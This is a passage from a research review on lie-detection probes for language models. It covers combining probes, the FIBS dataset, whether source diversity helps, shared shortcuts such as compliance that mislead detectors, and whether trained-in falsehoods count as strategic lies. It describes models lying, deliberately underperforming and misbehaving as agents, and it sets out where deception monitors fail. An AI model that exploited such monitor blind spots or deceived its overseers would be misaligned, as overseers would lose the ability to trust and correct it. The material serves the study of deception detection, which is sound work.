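Keeping the total at 1% means raising every threshold, which makes each probe miss more of the lies it was built to catch. The last column below assumes that scores follow bell curves, that the probe made for a particular lie puts it 3 standard deviations above honest answers on average, and that the other probes do not respond to it:

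| Probes | Honest answers flagged if each probe flags 1% | Share each may flag for a 1% total | Lies caught at a 1% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 75% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% | 58% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.063% | 41% |

On these assumptions, each specialized probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on its own kind of lie, and a single general detector with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch as many lies as all 16 together. Combining the probes reduces accuracy less if they make many of the same errors, but probes with such similar outputs also add little coverage. If the 16 types reduce to four signals, four probes would be a much better choice than 16.

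Al Zami and colleagues combined two detectors by adding their scores, instead of raising an alarm when either one fired. The first was their role-play direction for Llama 3.3 70B. They built the second to detect false claims of ignorance. They took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, wrote in the same denial of knowledge as the reply to both, and compared the model's activations on the two sets. Adding this second direction raised AUROC on Gender-Secret from 0.547 to 0.841.

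Adding the second direction helped detect the lies it was made for, but it added noise to the detection of other lies and raised more false alarms. With thresholds set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, the combination caught 47% of lies across five datasets, compared with 41% for the role-play direction alone, but it also flagged 7% of the honest answers in those datasets instead of 3%. With thresholds set to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, the combination caught 38% of lies, compared with 47% for the role-play direction alone. It also did worse in Aletheia's Quest, with an average AUROC of 0.657 compared with 0.705.

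Moustafa and colleagues suggest a gate that sends each conversation to the appropriate probe. Only one probe would score each answer, so false alarms would not add up across probes, but the gate would have to choose correctly. Luikham trained a classifier to sort answers into fabrication, omission and honesty. When trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, it recognized 99.5% of the honest answers but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. A gate that relied on such a classifier would fail on most of the deceptive answers. A gate might do better if it chose by setting, which is visible in the prompt, and sent role-play to one probe and questions about dangerous knowledge to another. In a new setting, however, the choice of probe would be a guess, and perhaps none of the probes would work.

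## Whether more sources help beyond more examples

Adding a source of lies to a training mix usually adds examples too, so either change could have produced the gain that Al Zami and colleagues saw from mixing. Liu and colleagues present evidence that variety helps, but it concerns errors rather than lies.

A cleaner test fixes the total number of training examples, N, and varies the number of sources, k, so that each source supplies N/k examples. It also matches the choice a team faces when it can collect only a fixed number of examples and must decide whether to take them from one source or many. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran this test with their dataset FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), which contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, roughly what other researchers call sources.

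### How FIBS makes its lies

The team built 19 of the 28 families, with about three quarters of the transcripts, by one method. They take a conversation that ends in a true or a false answer, add a follow-up question from the user, and add a reply. The label describes the reply and not the earlier answer, which gives four combinations:

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up question | Label |
|---|---|---|
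| True: Mars is named after the Roman god of war | Stands by the answer | Honest |
| True: Mars is named after the Roman god of war | Retracts it and names Demeter instead | Lie |
| False: the sloth is the fastest animal | Corrects the answer | Honest |
| False: the sloth is the fastest animal | Stands by the answer | Lie |

About half of the follow-up questions come from fixed lists, such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?", and a model wrote the rest for each conversation. To get most of the replies, the team gave a model a hidden instruction, then deleted the instruction from the transcript. Eight of these instructions are for lying after a true answer, three are for defending a false answer, and one is for admitting an error. A third of the replies are stock phrases. For example, "Yes, I was being straight with you" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so a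 probe cannot classify it from the reply alone.

Five of the other nine families consist mostly of lies that models told in deception games, under pressure from a user, or after a series of dishonest turns. The remaining four cover cases such as misreported tool results and very long documents.

The team generated 455,899 transcripts and kept each one only if four inexpensive judge models all agreed with its label. They then removed transcripts until reply length and message count no longer predicted the label, balanced lies against honest replies within each family, and capped each family at 8,000 transcripts. Judging by a sample that Claude Fable 5 reread, about 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

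### Four probe designs

All four designs use activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The parameter counts below are for Qwen3.5-397B, the model the team used for the diversity experiment.

| Design | What it reads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, with a separate linear probe for each layer | 24,582 |
| Perceptron | One token, with a small neural network for each layer | 6.3 million |
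| Covariance | All tokens of the last question and reply, with the layers combined | 3.2 million |
| Small transformer | All tokens of the last question and reply, with the layers combined | 7.3 million |

The linear and perceptron designs average their scores over layers. The covariance probe compresses each token's activations into a vector g of 64 numbers and computes

C = (1/n) Σ (g − ḡ)(g − ḡ)ᵀ,

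where n is the number of tokens and ḡ is the average vector. C records which of the 64 numbers rise and fall together over the course of the question and reply, and the probe bases its score on C and on a separate average over the tokens. The small transformer has four blocks, each of which passes information first between tokens and then between layers, so it can learn patterns that the other designs cannot express.

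On new transcripts from the FIBS families, the linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925 and the transformer reached 0.998. The transformer's advantage mostly disappears on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of AI agents that is not part of FIBS. AUROC there is the chance that a step the agent takes after it has begun to misbehave scores above an honest step. With all the training data, the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models, and the best AUROC was 0.987.

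For this test, the team appends the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the agent's reply, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The final score is

s("No") − s("Yes").

If something about the conversation raises both scores by the same amount, the subtraction cancels it.

### More rows from the same families

To measure the effect of quantity, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 3,000, 6,000, 15,000, 39,000 and 152,980 rows. (A row is one transcript, and they kept the remaining rows of FIBS out of training.) The four smaller sets drew equally on all 28 families. Scores on the outside test were still rising at the largest size. These are the gains in AUROC from the last step, which nearly quadruples the data:

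| Design | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Perceptron | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| Covariance | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Small transformer | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

All 12 gains are positive, and nine have a 95% interval that excludes zero, but most are tiny. The largest, 0.175, probably arose because the extra data happened to fix a training problem. The team chose its training settings on Qwen3.5-397B. In a follow-up check on Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, those settings suited every combination except the perceptron on Kimi K3, for which five other settings worked better.

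The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of more data, because the probes with more data also trained for longer. Each probe made one pass through its data in batches of 32, so the probes with 39,000 rows took about 1,200 training steps and those with 152,980 took about 4,800. When the team searched for good settings, the linear and perceptron probes nearly always performed best at the very end of the pass, which suggests that more training would have helped. Going through the smaller set four times might therefore produce some of the gain without new data.

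Still, Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on a single kind of lie, and the probes soon stopped improving on other kinds. Extra examples may help only when the training mix is broad, but the quantity experiment can't confirm this because it never used fewer than 28 families.

### The same rows from more families

The diversity experiment does vary the families. For each of ten random orderings of the 28 families, the team took the first k families and drew N/k rows from each, half of them lies. The table shows how many rows each family then contributes:

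| Total rows | 1 family | 3 families | 7 families | 14 families | 28 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 429 | 214 | 107 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 857 | 429 | 214 |
| 15,000 | – | 5,000 | 2,143 | 1,071 | 536 |
| 39,000 | – | – | – | 2,786 | 1,393 |

The blank cells are combinations that the families are too small to fill. The team does not list the family counts for 15,000 rows, but the number of probes implies there were four, most likely the ones shown. Each of the 16 combinations was run with four designs and ten orderings, which makes 640 probes, all for Qwen3.5-397B. The probes in each row of the table train on the same amount of data, so the number of training steps should no longer matter.

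The team then compared every pair of family counts at the same total size, for each design. They counted a gain or loss as clear if its 95% interval excluded zero. Of the 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a clear loss. If variety had no effect, chance would produce about three clear gains and three clear losses. The comparisons overlap heavily, so this is only a rough guide, but 16 gains and one loss are hard to attribute to chance.

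Fifteen of the 16 gains occurred at 6,000 rows. Nine of those were gains over a single family, raising AUROC by 0.016 to 0.049 for the linear and perceptron probes and by 0.038 for the transformer. The covariance probe showed no clear gain over a single family. Changing the number of families moved the average AUROC by at most 0.015 at 15,000 rows and 0.005 at 39,000 rows. The only loss was 0.003, for the perceptron at 39,000 rows.

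At 3,000 rows, the scores were too erratic to show whether more families helped. The transformer's scores varied most with all 28 families. Those ten runs differed only in which rows they drew, so their variation came from the training, not the choice of families.

Even the gains at 6,000 rows are a little doubtful. Eleven of the 28 families contain fewer than 5,000 rows, too few to fill a 6,000-row training set alone, and the paper does not explain what happened when one of them came first in an ordering. If the probe trained on fewer rows in those cases, some of the apparent gain from variety came from adding more rows.

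The results at 39,000 rows also suggest that the other families could replace any single one. If leaving out one family lowered AUROC by 0.10, the random 14-family mixes would score 0.05 below the full mix on average, because half of them would lack that family. The observed difference was at most 0.005, which suggests that no single family added more than about 0.01.

### How different the 28 families are

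The families may be much less varied than their number suggests, so variety may still matter at 15,000 rows. The 19 follow-up families differ in the conversation before the lie, which may be about medicine, arithmetic or how to make pani puri, but most of the lies come from the same 11 hidden instructions. Natarajan and colleagues found that the facts in the training data mattered far less to a probe than the instruction to deceive. Adding another follow-up family is more like changing the facts than changing the instruction.

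Some families also share material. Two start from the same collection of ordinary chats, two from Liars' Bench, two from how-to articles, and two from the same tool-use episodes. About a sixth of another family, Lies v2, reuses prompts from the MASK benchmark, which also has its own family.

This overlap weakens the comparison at 39,000 rows most. About 98% of random selections of 14 families from the 28 include at least one of the five families with lies from games, pressure and dishonest conversations, so going from 14 to 28 rarely adds a broad type of lie that was missing. The comparison at 15,000 rows is more informative because more than half of random selections of three families include none of those five. Nobody has compared one family with 28 at either size.

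The outside test has its own limits:

- It covers one type of setting. Ten orderings reduce the uncertainty about which families went into the mix, but they add nothing about other tests. Variety might matter most for a detector that has to cope with many kinds of lie, and a single test can't show that.
- The agents misbehaved because their system prompt told them to. A family that teaches a probe to detect lies nobody instructed could be useless here and valuable elsewhere. The team's tests on hidden goals, misleading hints and censored topics involve less direct instruction, but the diversity experiment did not use them.
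- The diversity experiment reports only AUROC, so any effect of variety on recall is unknown. With all the training data and a 1% false-positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the perceptron caught 22% of the steps it should have flagged and the covariance probe 73%, although their AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other.

### Why two studies of mixed training disagree

Hopkins and colleagues found that a mix of sources barely improved on prompting for unseen kinds of lie, whereas probes trained on FIBS transferred well to an outside test. About variety itself, the two studies disagree less than this suggests. Hopkins and colleagues saw no benefit from combining datasets, and Hollinsworth and colleagues saw a small benefit at 6,000 rows that had nearly disappeared by 39,000. The real disagreement is over whether a detector trained on a mix works on something new, and the studies differ in several ways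 that could explain it:

| | Hopkins and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 5,000 per half of the settings | Up to 152,980 |
| Detector | Gemma 3, fine-tuned with LoRA | Probes on an unchanged model |
| Who wrote the lies | Mainly the open models under study | Mostly models other than the one probed |
| Question | A few wordings of "Did you lie?" | Many different questions |
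| Label describes | The answer before the question | Usually the reply to the question |
| Test | The other half of the kinds of lie | An agent benchmark |

Too little training data could explain the weak transfer, since the FIBS probes kept improving with more rows. It does not explain why variety failed to help, because Hopkins and colleagues used about as much data as the 6,000-row condition in FIBS, where adding more families helped most.

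**The type of detector** may also matter. Unlike fine-tuning, a probe cannot damage the model's existing ability to recognize lies, and Hopkins and colleagues suggest that methods based on a model's internal representations might work better. But switching to probes is not enough. Moustafa and colleagues trained six probe designs on data from outside the test sets, and these averaged between 0.41 and 0.48 AUROC on four Liars' Bench datasets. A design that could use interactions between activations did no better than the linear ones. Cooney and colleagues retrained the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, replacing its single kind of instructed pair with the more varied pairs from Natarajan and colleagues. Median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81, and balanced accuracy on Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82. Probes may need a training set that is both large and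 varied, which neither experiment provided.

**Who wrote the lies** matters less than Hopkins and colleagues expected. The probed model wrote almost none of the text in FIBS, and 47% of the replies came from Gemma 3 27B, either the original or a version that no longer refuses requests. The FIBS probes still transferred to Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron agents.

Authorship can mislead a detector. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained a detector of deliberate underperformance on numerical summaries of text. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the test compared text from the same model, because it had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. A probe might similarly use Gemma's style to do well on FIBS, but that would not help on the agent benchmark, where the experimenters fill in the same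 "No" and "Yes" after every step. Neither study compares a model's own lies with other models' lies in the same scenarios, so the effect of authorship on transfer remains unknown.

The question and the label are more promising explanations. Some of the labels that Hopkins and colleagues used depend on why the model gave an earlier answer, which the model may be unable to determine. In FIBS, the conversation or common knowledge normally settles whether the reply is true. The FIBS labels are also probably more consistent, because FIBS discards every transcript on which its judges disagree, but this leaves out the borderline cases that a detector would meet in use. The wording of the question matters less, at least for large models. On the agent benchmark, switching between three questions changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen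 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

**The test** may account for much of the remaining difference in results. The agent benchmark differs from FIBS, the probes' training data, in subject matter but resembles it in two ways. In both, the probe scores a short reply to a question about earlier conduct, and a false reply contradicts something in the model's context, which in the benchmark is the instruction to misbehave. The kinds of lie that Hopkins and colleagues held out have less in common with the data they trained on. Their detectors might do well on the agent benchmark, and the FIBS probes might do badly on the half of the settings that Hopkins and colleagues held out.

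To test the FIBS probes fairly on those settings, researchers would have to retrain the probes without the FIBS families that contain some of the same kinds of lie. One such family is Lies v2, which includes deliberate underperformance, unfaithful reasoning and both forms of sycophancy.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The experiment that could decide between these explanations is a leave-one-family-out test at matched size, with both types of detector. It would need five steps:

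1. Merge related families, so that no close relative of the held-out lies remains in training. The two how-to families would form one group, for example, and all the families with sycophantic lies another. Suppose this leaves 12 groups.
2. Hold out one group at a time. Train on 1, 4 or all 11 of the others, with either 6,000 or 24,000 rows in total and the same number of training steps.
3. On each training set, train a probe and a LoRA fine-tune of the same model, with the same questions.
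4. Test both on the held-out group, and give the prompted baseline for the same model. Include some lies in their original form, without the follow-up question, so that a shared format can't produce the transfer.
5. Repeat with five random draws of groups and rows.

This comes to 12 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 720 detectors. Half are probes, which take little compute to train. A single group with 24,000 rows would exceed FIBS's current cap of 8,000, but the team could probably extract more transcripts, because they chose that cap and stopped screening large families once they had enough to reach it.

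The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result on held-out groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both detectors improve with more groups at a fixed size | Variety helps, and the mix in the first study was too narrow or too badly labelled |
| Only the probes improve with more groups | Fine-tuning was the obstacle |
| Both improve with more rows but not with more groups | Quantity matters and variety does not |
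| Neither improves with more rows or more groups | The FIBS probes did well on the agent benchmark because it resembles their training data |

Repeating the test with lies that the probed model wrote itself, in the same scenarios, would show whether authorship matters as well.

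## Whether the sources share the same shortcuts

Training a lie detector on more sources of lies can make it rely less on shortcuts found in only one source, but not on a shortcut that all the sources share. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies lying in the training data but is not itself lying. For example, if all 20 sources in a training set use prompts that push the model to deceive, the detector can learn to recognize those prompts instead of the lies, and adding a 21st source of the same kind would not correct this.

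### A worked example

Suppose a detector can use several features, each a number computed from the activations. One is a general signal of lying, which averages 1 unit higher for lies than for honest answers in every source. The rest are shortcuts, each of which averages 3 units higher for lies in the sources where it works and shows no average difference elsewhere. Each feature varies independently around its average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each source supplies the same number of examples, half of them lies, and there are enough examples for the averages to be exact.

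The detector is a difference of means, so its weight on each feature is the feature's average over all the training lies minus its average over all the honest answers.

Say that each of K sources has its own shortcut. The general signal gets a weight of 1. Each shortcut works in only one source out of K, so its average gap in the pooled data, and hence its weight, is 3/K. In a new source with none of these shortcuts, only the general signal separates lies from honest answers, and their average scores differ by 1 × 1 = 1. The shortcut features still add noise. The variance of the score is the sum of the squared weights,

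1² + K × (3/K)² = 1 + 9/K.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

d = 1/√(1 + 9/K),

and AUROC is Φ(d/√2), as in the earlier example with negated statements. It rises from 0.59 with one source to 0.65 with four and 0.73 with 28. The ceiling is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, which is what the general signal achieves alone.

If all the sources share one shortcut, its gap in the pooled data is 3 however many sources there are, so its weight is 3. In a new source without the shortcut, d is 1/√(1 + 9) and AUROC stays at 0.59. If the new source reverses the shortcut, so that it averages 3 units lower for lies, the scores differ by 1 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −8, d is −8/√10, or −2.53, and AUROC falls to 0.04.

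If half of the training sources reverse the shared shortcut, the gaps of 3 and −3 average to zero, so the detector gives the shortcut no weight and uses only the general signal. Two sources are then enough to reach the ceiling of 0.76, which 28 sources with separate shortcuts do not reach.

| Training mix | AUROC on its own sources | New source without a shortcut | New source with a trained shortcut reversed |
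|---|---|---|---|
| 1 source | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 4 sources, separate shortcuts | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 28 sources, separate shortcuts | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Any number of sources, one shared shortcut | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 2 sources, shortcut reversed in one | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A leave-one-source-out test would be badly misleading here. When all the sources share a shortcut, the held-out source has it too, so a detector that relies on the shortcut scores 0.99. The detector that would do best on a new source without the shortcut scores only 0.76 on the same test.

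The example also fits some results from real detectors. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than the kind of lie did, which we would expect if detectors transfer well between sources that share a shortcut. Hollinsworth and colleagues found nearly flat scores at 39,000 rows, which could mean either that their balancing had already removed the important shortcuts or that all 28 families share the ones that remain.

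Difference-of-means detectors are cruder than most real probes, which matters when only some of the training data reverse a shortcut. If a third of the data reverse it, such a detector gives the shortcut a weight of 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1, and AUROC on a reversed source is still only 0.16. But the shortcut's variance among the lies rises from 1 to 3, because its direction differs between sources. A detector that divides each weight by the feature's variance would give the shortcut a weight of 1/3 and reach an AUROC of 0.50 on the reversed source. Logistic regression behaves more like this second detector, so it can benefit more from a minority of reversed examples.

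### When two labels always agree

A real experiment closely resembles the worst case in the table. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes to recover the true bit from the activations just before the answer.

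With allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether it is meant to find the true bit or the called-for answer. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned to find the called-for answer ranks the true bits backwards.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, probes trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000. The probes trained on both groups had about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for those trained on allies, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal size. But the extra examples alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because more ally examples could not have determined which of the two labels the probe was meant to learn.

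These probes recover a fact rather than classify answers as lies. The fact is also in the prompt, so they may just be finding a copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the fact by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both allies and rivals still reached 1.000, but only in later layers, which suggests it wasn't just finding a copy from the prompt.

Training data that fit more than one feature do not always lead a probe to the wrong one. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. Jayabahu compared two probes in Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on allies under a different wording of the system prompt. Both were perfect on held-out allies, so testing on more allies could not have shown which would work on rivals. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the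 other 0.986.

Instructed pairs have a similar weakness, because they are labeled by the instruction and not by whether the model lied. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that did not mention the bit, and probes could still distinguish the honest instruction from the deceptive one. A high score on instructed pairs is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector for Llama 3.3 70B with an overall AUROC of 0.98. The detector separated truthful responses almost perfectly from deceptive responses that the prompt had asked for, but it barely separated them from deceptive responses that the prompt had not asked for.

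### One shortcut in many training sets

Researchers can check whether training sets share a shortcut by testing probes trained on each set against the same suspected shortcut. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with eight earlier linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data, and with a chat-adapted version of one of them.

Their main test uses 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The team kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as assistants and falsely in character. In the harder version, both answers follow the same persona prompt.

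Three smaller tests each set the truth against one possible shortcut:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable than false ones. In this test, the model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds, it finds the wrong answer more probable in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt casts the model as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves it free to agree or disagree with her. The false answer matches her belief.
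- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the false answer is "[11]", which obeys, and the true answer is "(13)", which does not.

A probe that relies on one of these shortcuts should score below 0.5 on the matching test. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Personas, different prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
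|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructed pairs, direction of greatest variation | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructed pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
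| "Did you lie?" after instructed lies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements in a chat, plus answers that conflict with instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

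Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4 on compliance. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked the persona answers mostly backwards, so it is hardly an exception. Several teams made these training sets by quite different methods, yet nearly all of the resulting probes treat disobedience as a sign of lying. Nobody has trained a probe on all nine sets together, but the worked example suggests that pooling them would not remove a shortcut they share. Likelihood and persona belief caused errors in only some of the probes, so pooling might dilute those shortcuts.

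A larger training set did not prevent the compliance shortcut either. DolusChat is by far the largest of the training sets, with 129,776 responses, yet its probe had the lowest compliance score. The probe did well when both persona answers followed the same prompt, perhaps because DolusChat pairs a true and a false response to the same prompt, a design that removed one shortcut but not the compliance shortcut.

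The number of training sets that share a shortcut also depends on the model. On compliance, seven of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 with Gemma 3 27B, but only four did with Gemma 4 31B.

### Adding examples that conflict with the shortcut

The last row of the table is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. A third of its training data is questions that come with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The team labelled "Yes" honest and "No" a lie. In these examples, the lie follows the instruction and is also the more probable answer.

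Adding the new questions raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. On personas with the same prompt, the gain was larger on the other two models than on Llama, with AUROC rising from 0.668 to 0.900 on Gemma 3 and from 0.215 to 0.988 on Gemma 4. The new questions also introduced a third topic, chemical symbols, but a Llama probe without that topic still scored 0.975, so the gain probably came from the conflict with the instruction rather than the extra topic.

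In the worked example, a shortcut was reversed in a third of the data, and the AUROC was at most 0.50 on the data where it was reversed. The real probe did far better, which suggests that the general signal for simple facts is much stronger than assumed in the example.

The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since the team designed the training data to remove that shortcut. The persona results are better evidence, but they are not fully independent, because when both answers come after a persona prompt, the false answer is again the one that obeys it. The probe was also weaker on some fictional worlds, scoring 0.693 on Gemma 3 when the persona was a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

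Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three shortcut tests but only 0.171 on personas with the same prompt. The team does not know what else misled it. Lin and colleagues' detector had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. If that was its only shortcut, it would also have passed all three tests.

Adding training data can correct one kind of false positive without correcting others. Levy (2024), in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, trained a probe for Mistral 7B on instructed pairs. It detected lies, but it also flagged fiction, correct reasoning and working code. Levy then added pairs of fiction and lies, with the fiction labelled honest. The probe stopped flagging fiction and still detected requested lies, but it continued to flag reasoning and code. The correction worked with logistic regression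 but failed with a difference of means, probably because stories differ from lies in so many superficial ways that those differences outweighed the rest.

### Restricting what the probe can use

Instead of adding data, researchers can keep a probe from using features that seem peculiar to its source. In the worked example, removing the shortcut features raises the AUROC of a probe trained on a single source from 0.59 to 0.76. This would work even on a shortcut that every available source shares, if someone can recognize it.

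*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests two ways of choosing a probe's features. Both start from the top 100 principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's role-play activations, and both fit the probe's weights only on role-play.

The first method is a greedy search. The researchers started with no components, repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the test source, and stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They searched on four fifths of the test source and measured AUROC on the remaining fifth. The resulting scores nearly matched those of probes trained on the test source. However, the search used labelled lies of the kind to be detected, so these scores are an upper limit rather than a measure of transfer to an unseen kind of lie.

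The ordinary probe went wrong by relying on the features that best separated lies from honest answers in role-play, which were mostly not the ones that worked elsewhere. When the researchers kept only the components on which it relied most, transfer was no better than with the full activations.

The second method uses no data from the test source. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well the component was likely to generalize. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on one insider-trading test, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

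Even here, the choice of layer may have reflected some knowledge of the test sources. The researchers used the layer that had transferred best in the work of Ying and colleagues, whose tests included insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

### Directions built without labelled lies

Al Zami and colleagues restrict the detector to a single direction and use no labelled lies to find it. For their role-play direction, a model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. Every character answers the same questions under five system prompts. A second model judges how clearly each answer fits the character, and the team keeps only those with the top score, which on Llama was 3,599 out of 5,250. The direction is

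d = (average over deceptive characters) − (average over honest characters),

where each character contributes its average activation vector. Averaging dilutes the quirks of individual characters, as adding sources dilutes separate shortcuts in the worked example. It cannot remove a manner of speaking that all the deceptive characters share.

The team started with eight deceptive and seven honest characters from earlier work. They added four characters who deny knowledge they have (such as one who pretends to be a novice) and six honest counterparts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction from the expanded set had an average AUROC of 0.916 across six sources, compared with 0.832 for the original characters and 0.732 for probes trained on one source.

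The direction's advantage over mixed training is much less clear. Without the harm-pressure knowledge report, the direction averaged 0.917 and probes trained on all the other sources averaged 0.915. A direction from five flattering and five blunt characters, none of them deceptive, did better than both, at 0.936. These directions may therefore detect something that isn't specific to deception.

The results also varied by model. The direction beat single-source probes by 0.094 on Mistral and 0.175 on Gemma, but trailed them by 0.106 on Qwen. Qwen stayed fully in character in only 28% of its answers. New prompts raised this to 69%, but the direction still trailed by 0.090.

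On the harm-pressure knowledge report, the role-play directions mostly responded to wording. A direction built only from the ten new characters flagged 88% of the lies, nearly all of which deny knowledge, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials. Among replies with identical wording, the full direction scored 0.721, which is within the range of scores for random directions.

Their second direction, the knowledge direction, targets false claims of ignorance. It removes this shortcut by design, because the same denials follow both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. The table gives AUROCs on replies with matched wording, next to the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceed:

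| Model | Knowledge direction | Top 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma test had only 34 lies, so it provides only weak evidence. On Llama, the knowledge direction did not clearly outperform an ordinary probe trained on instructed pairs. The questions also still differed after the replies were matched. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the questions' topic or form.

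Neither direction uses labelled lies, but the test data influenced both. The team designed the ten new characters and the knowledge direction after seeing the original characters fail on the harm-pressure knowledge report dataset. The knowledge direction also copies that dataset's question template and one of its denials. The dataset was therefore no longer unseen, and it accounts for about two thirds of the gain from the new characters.

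Two checks were less exposed to this problem. The role-play direction scored 0.977 and the ordinary probe 0.971, not a clear difference, on lies that Llama told under system prompts the team had not used elsewhere. The team also tested whether their choice of characters mattered by adding random characters to other random sets of characters. About one in six of these additions raised the average AUROC by as much as the ten designed characters had.

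## Whether mixed training reaches trained-in and unprompted lies

In most training sources, a prompt orders the lie or sets up a role that calls for it, and a detector can use that prompt as a shortcut. Strategic lies come without such a prompt. Trained-in lies are the usual substitute for strategic ones, because the model lies with no instruction in its context. But they are a fair test only if the model is lying, and Smith and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it often is.

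### Falsehoods that may not be lies

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, so only the bluff is strategic deception. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the opossum, because it may have learned a response to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Training with a trigger might even teach a model that the trigger changes which answer is right, in which case the model believes what it says.

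Role-play makes it unclear in a different way whether a false statement is a lie. In one MASK scenario, the model plays the guard of a secret facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own rigid posture. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when a system prompt said that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They think this prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it claimed to be Qwen, whereas its assurance to the President was closer to fiction than to deceit.

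Researchers can try to implant a belief in a model by fine-tuning it on invented documents that treat some claim as fact, then have the model lie about that claim. But they still have to check whether the model believes the claim, and sometimes it doesn't, especially if the claim is implausible.

Labelling reflexes as lies can harm a training mix. Smith and colleagues expect simple forms of deception to use different mechanisms in the model from strategic deception. A detector that responded only to strategic deception might therefore ignore reflexes, and training would penalize it for that.

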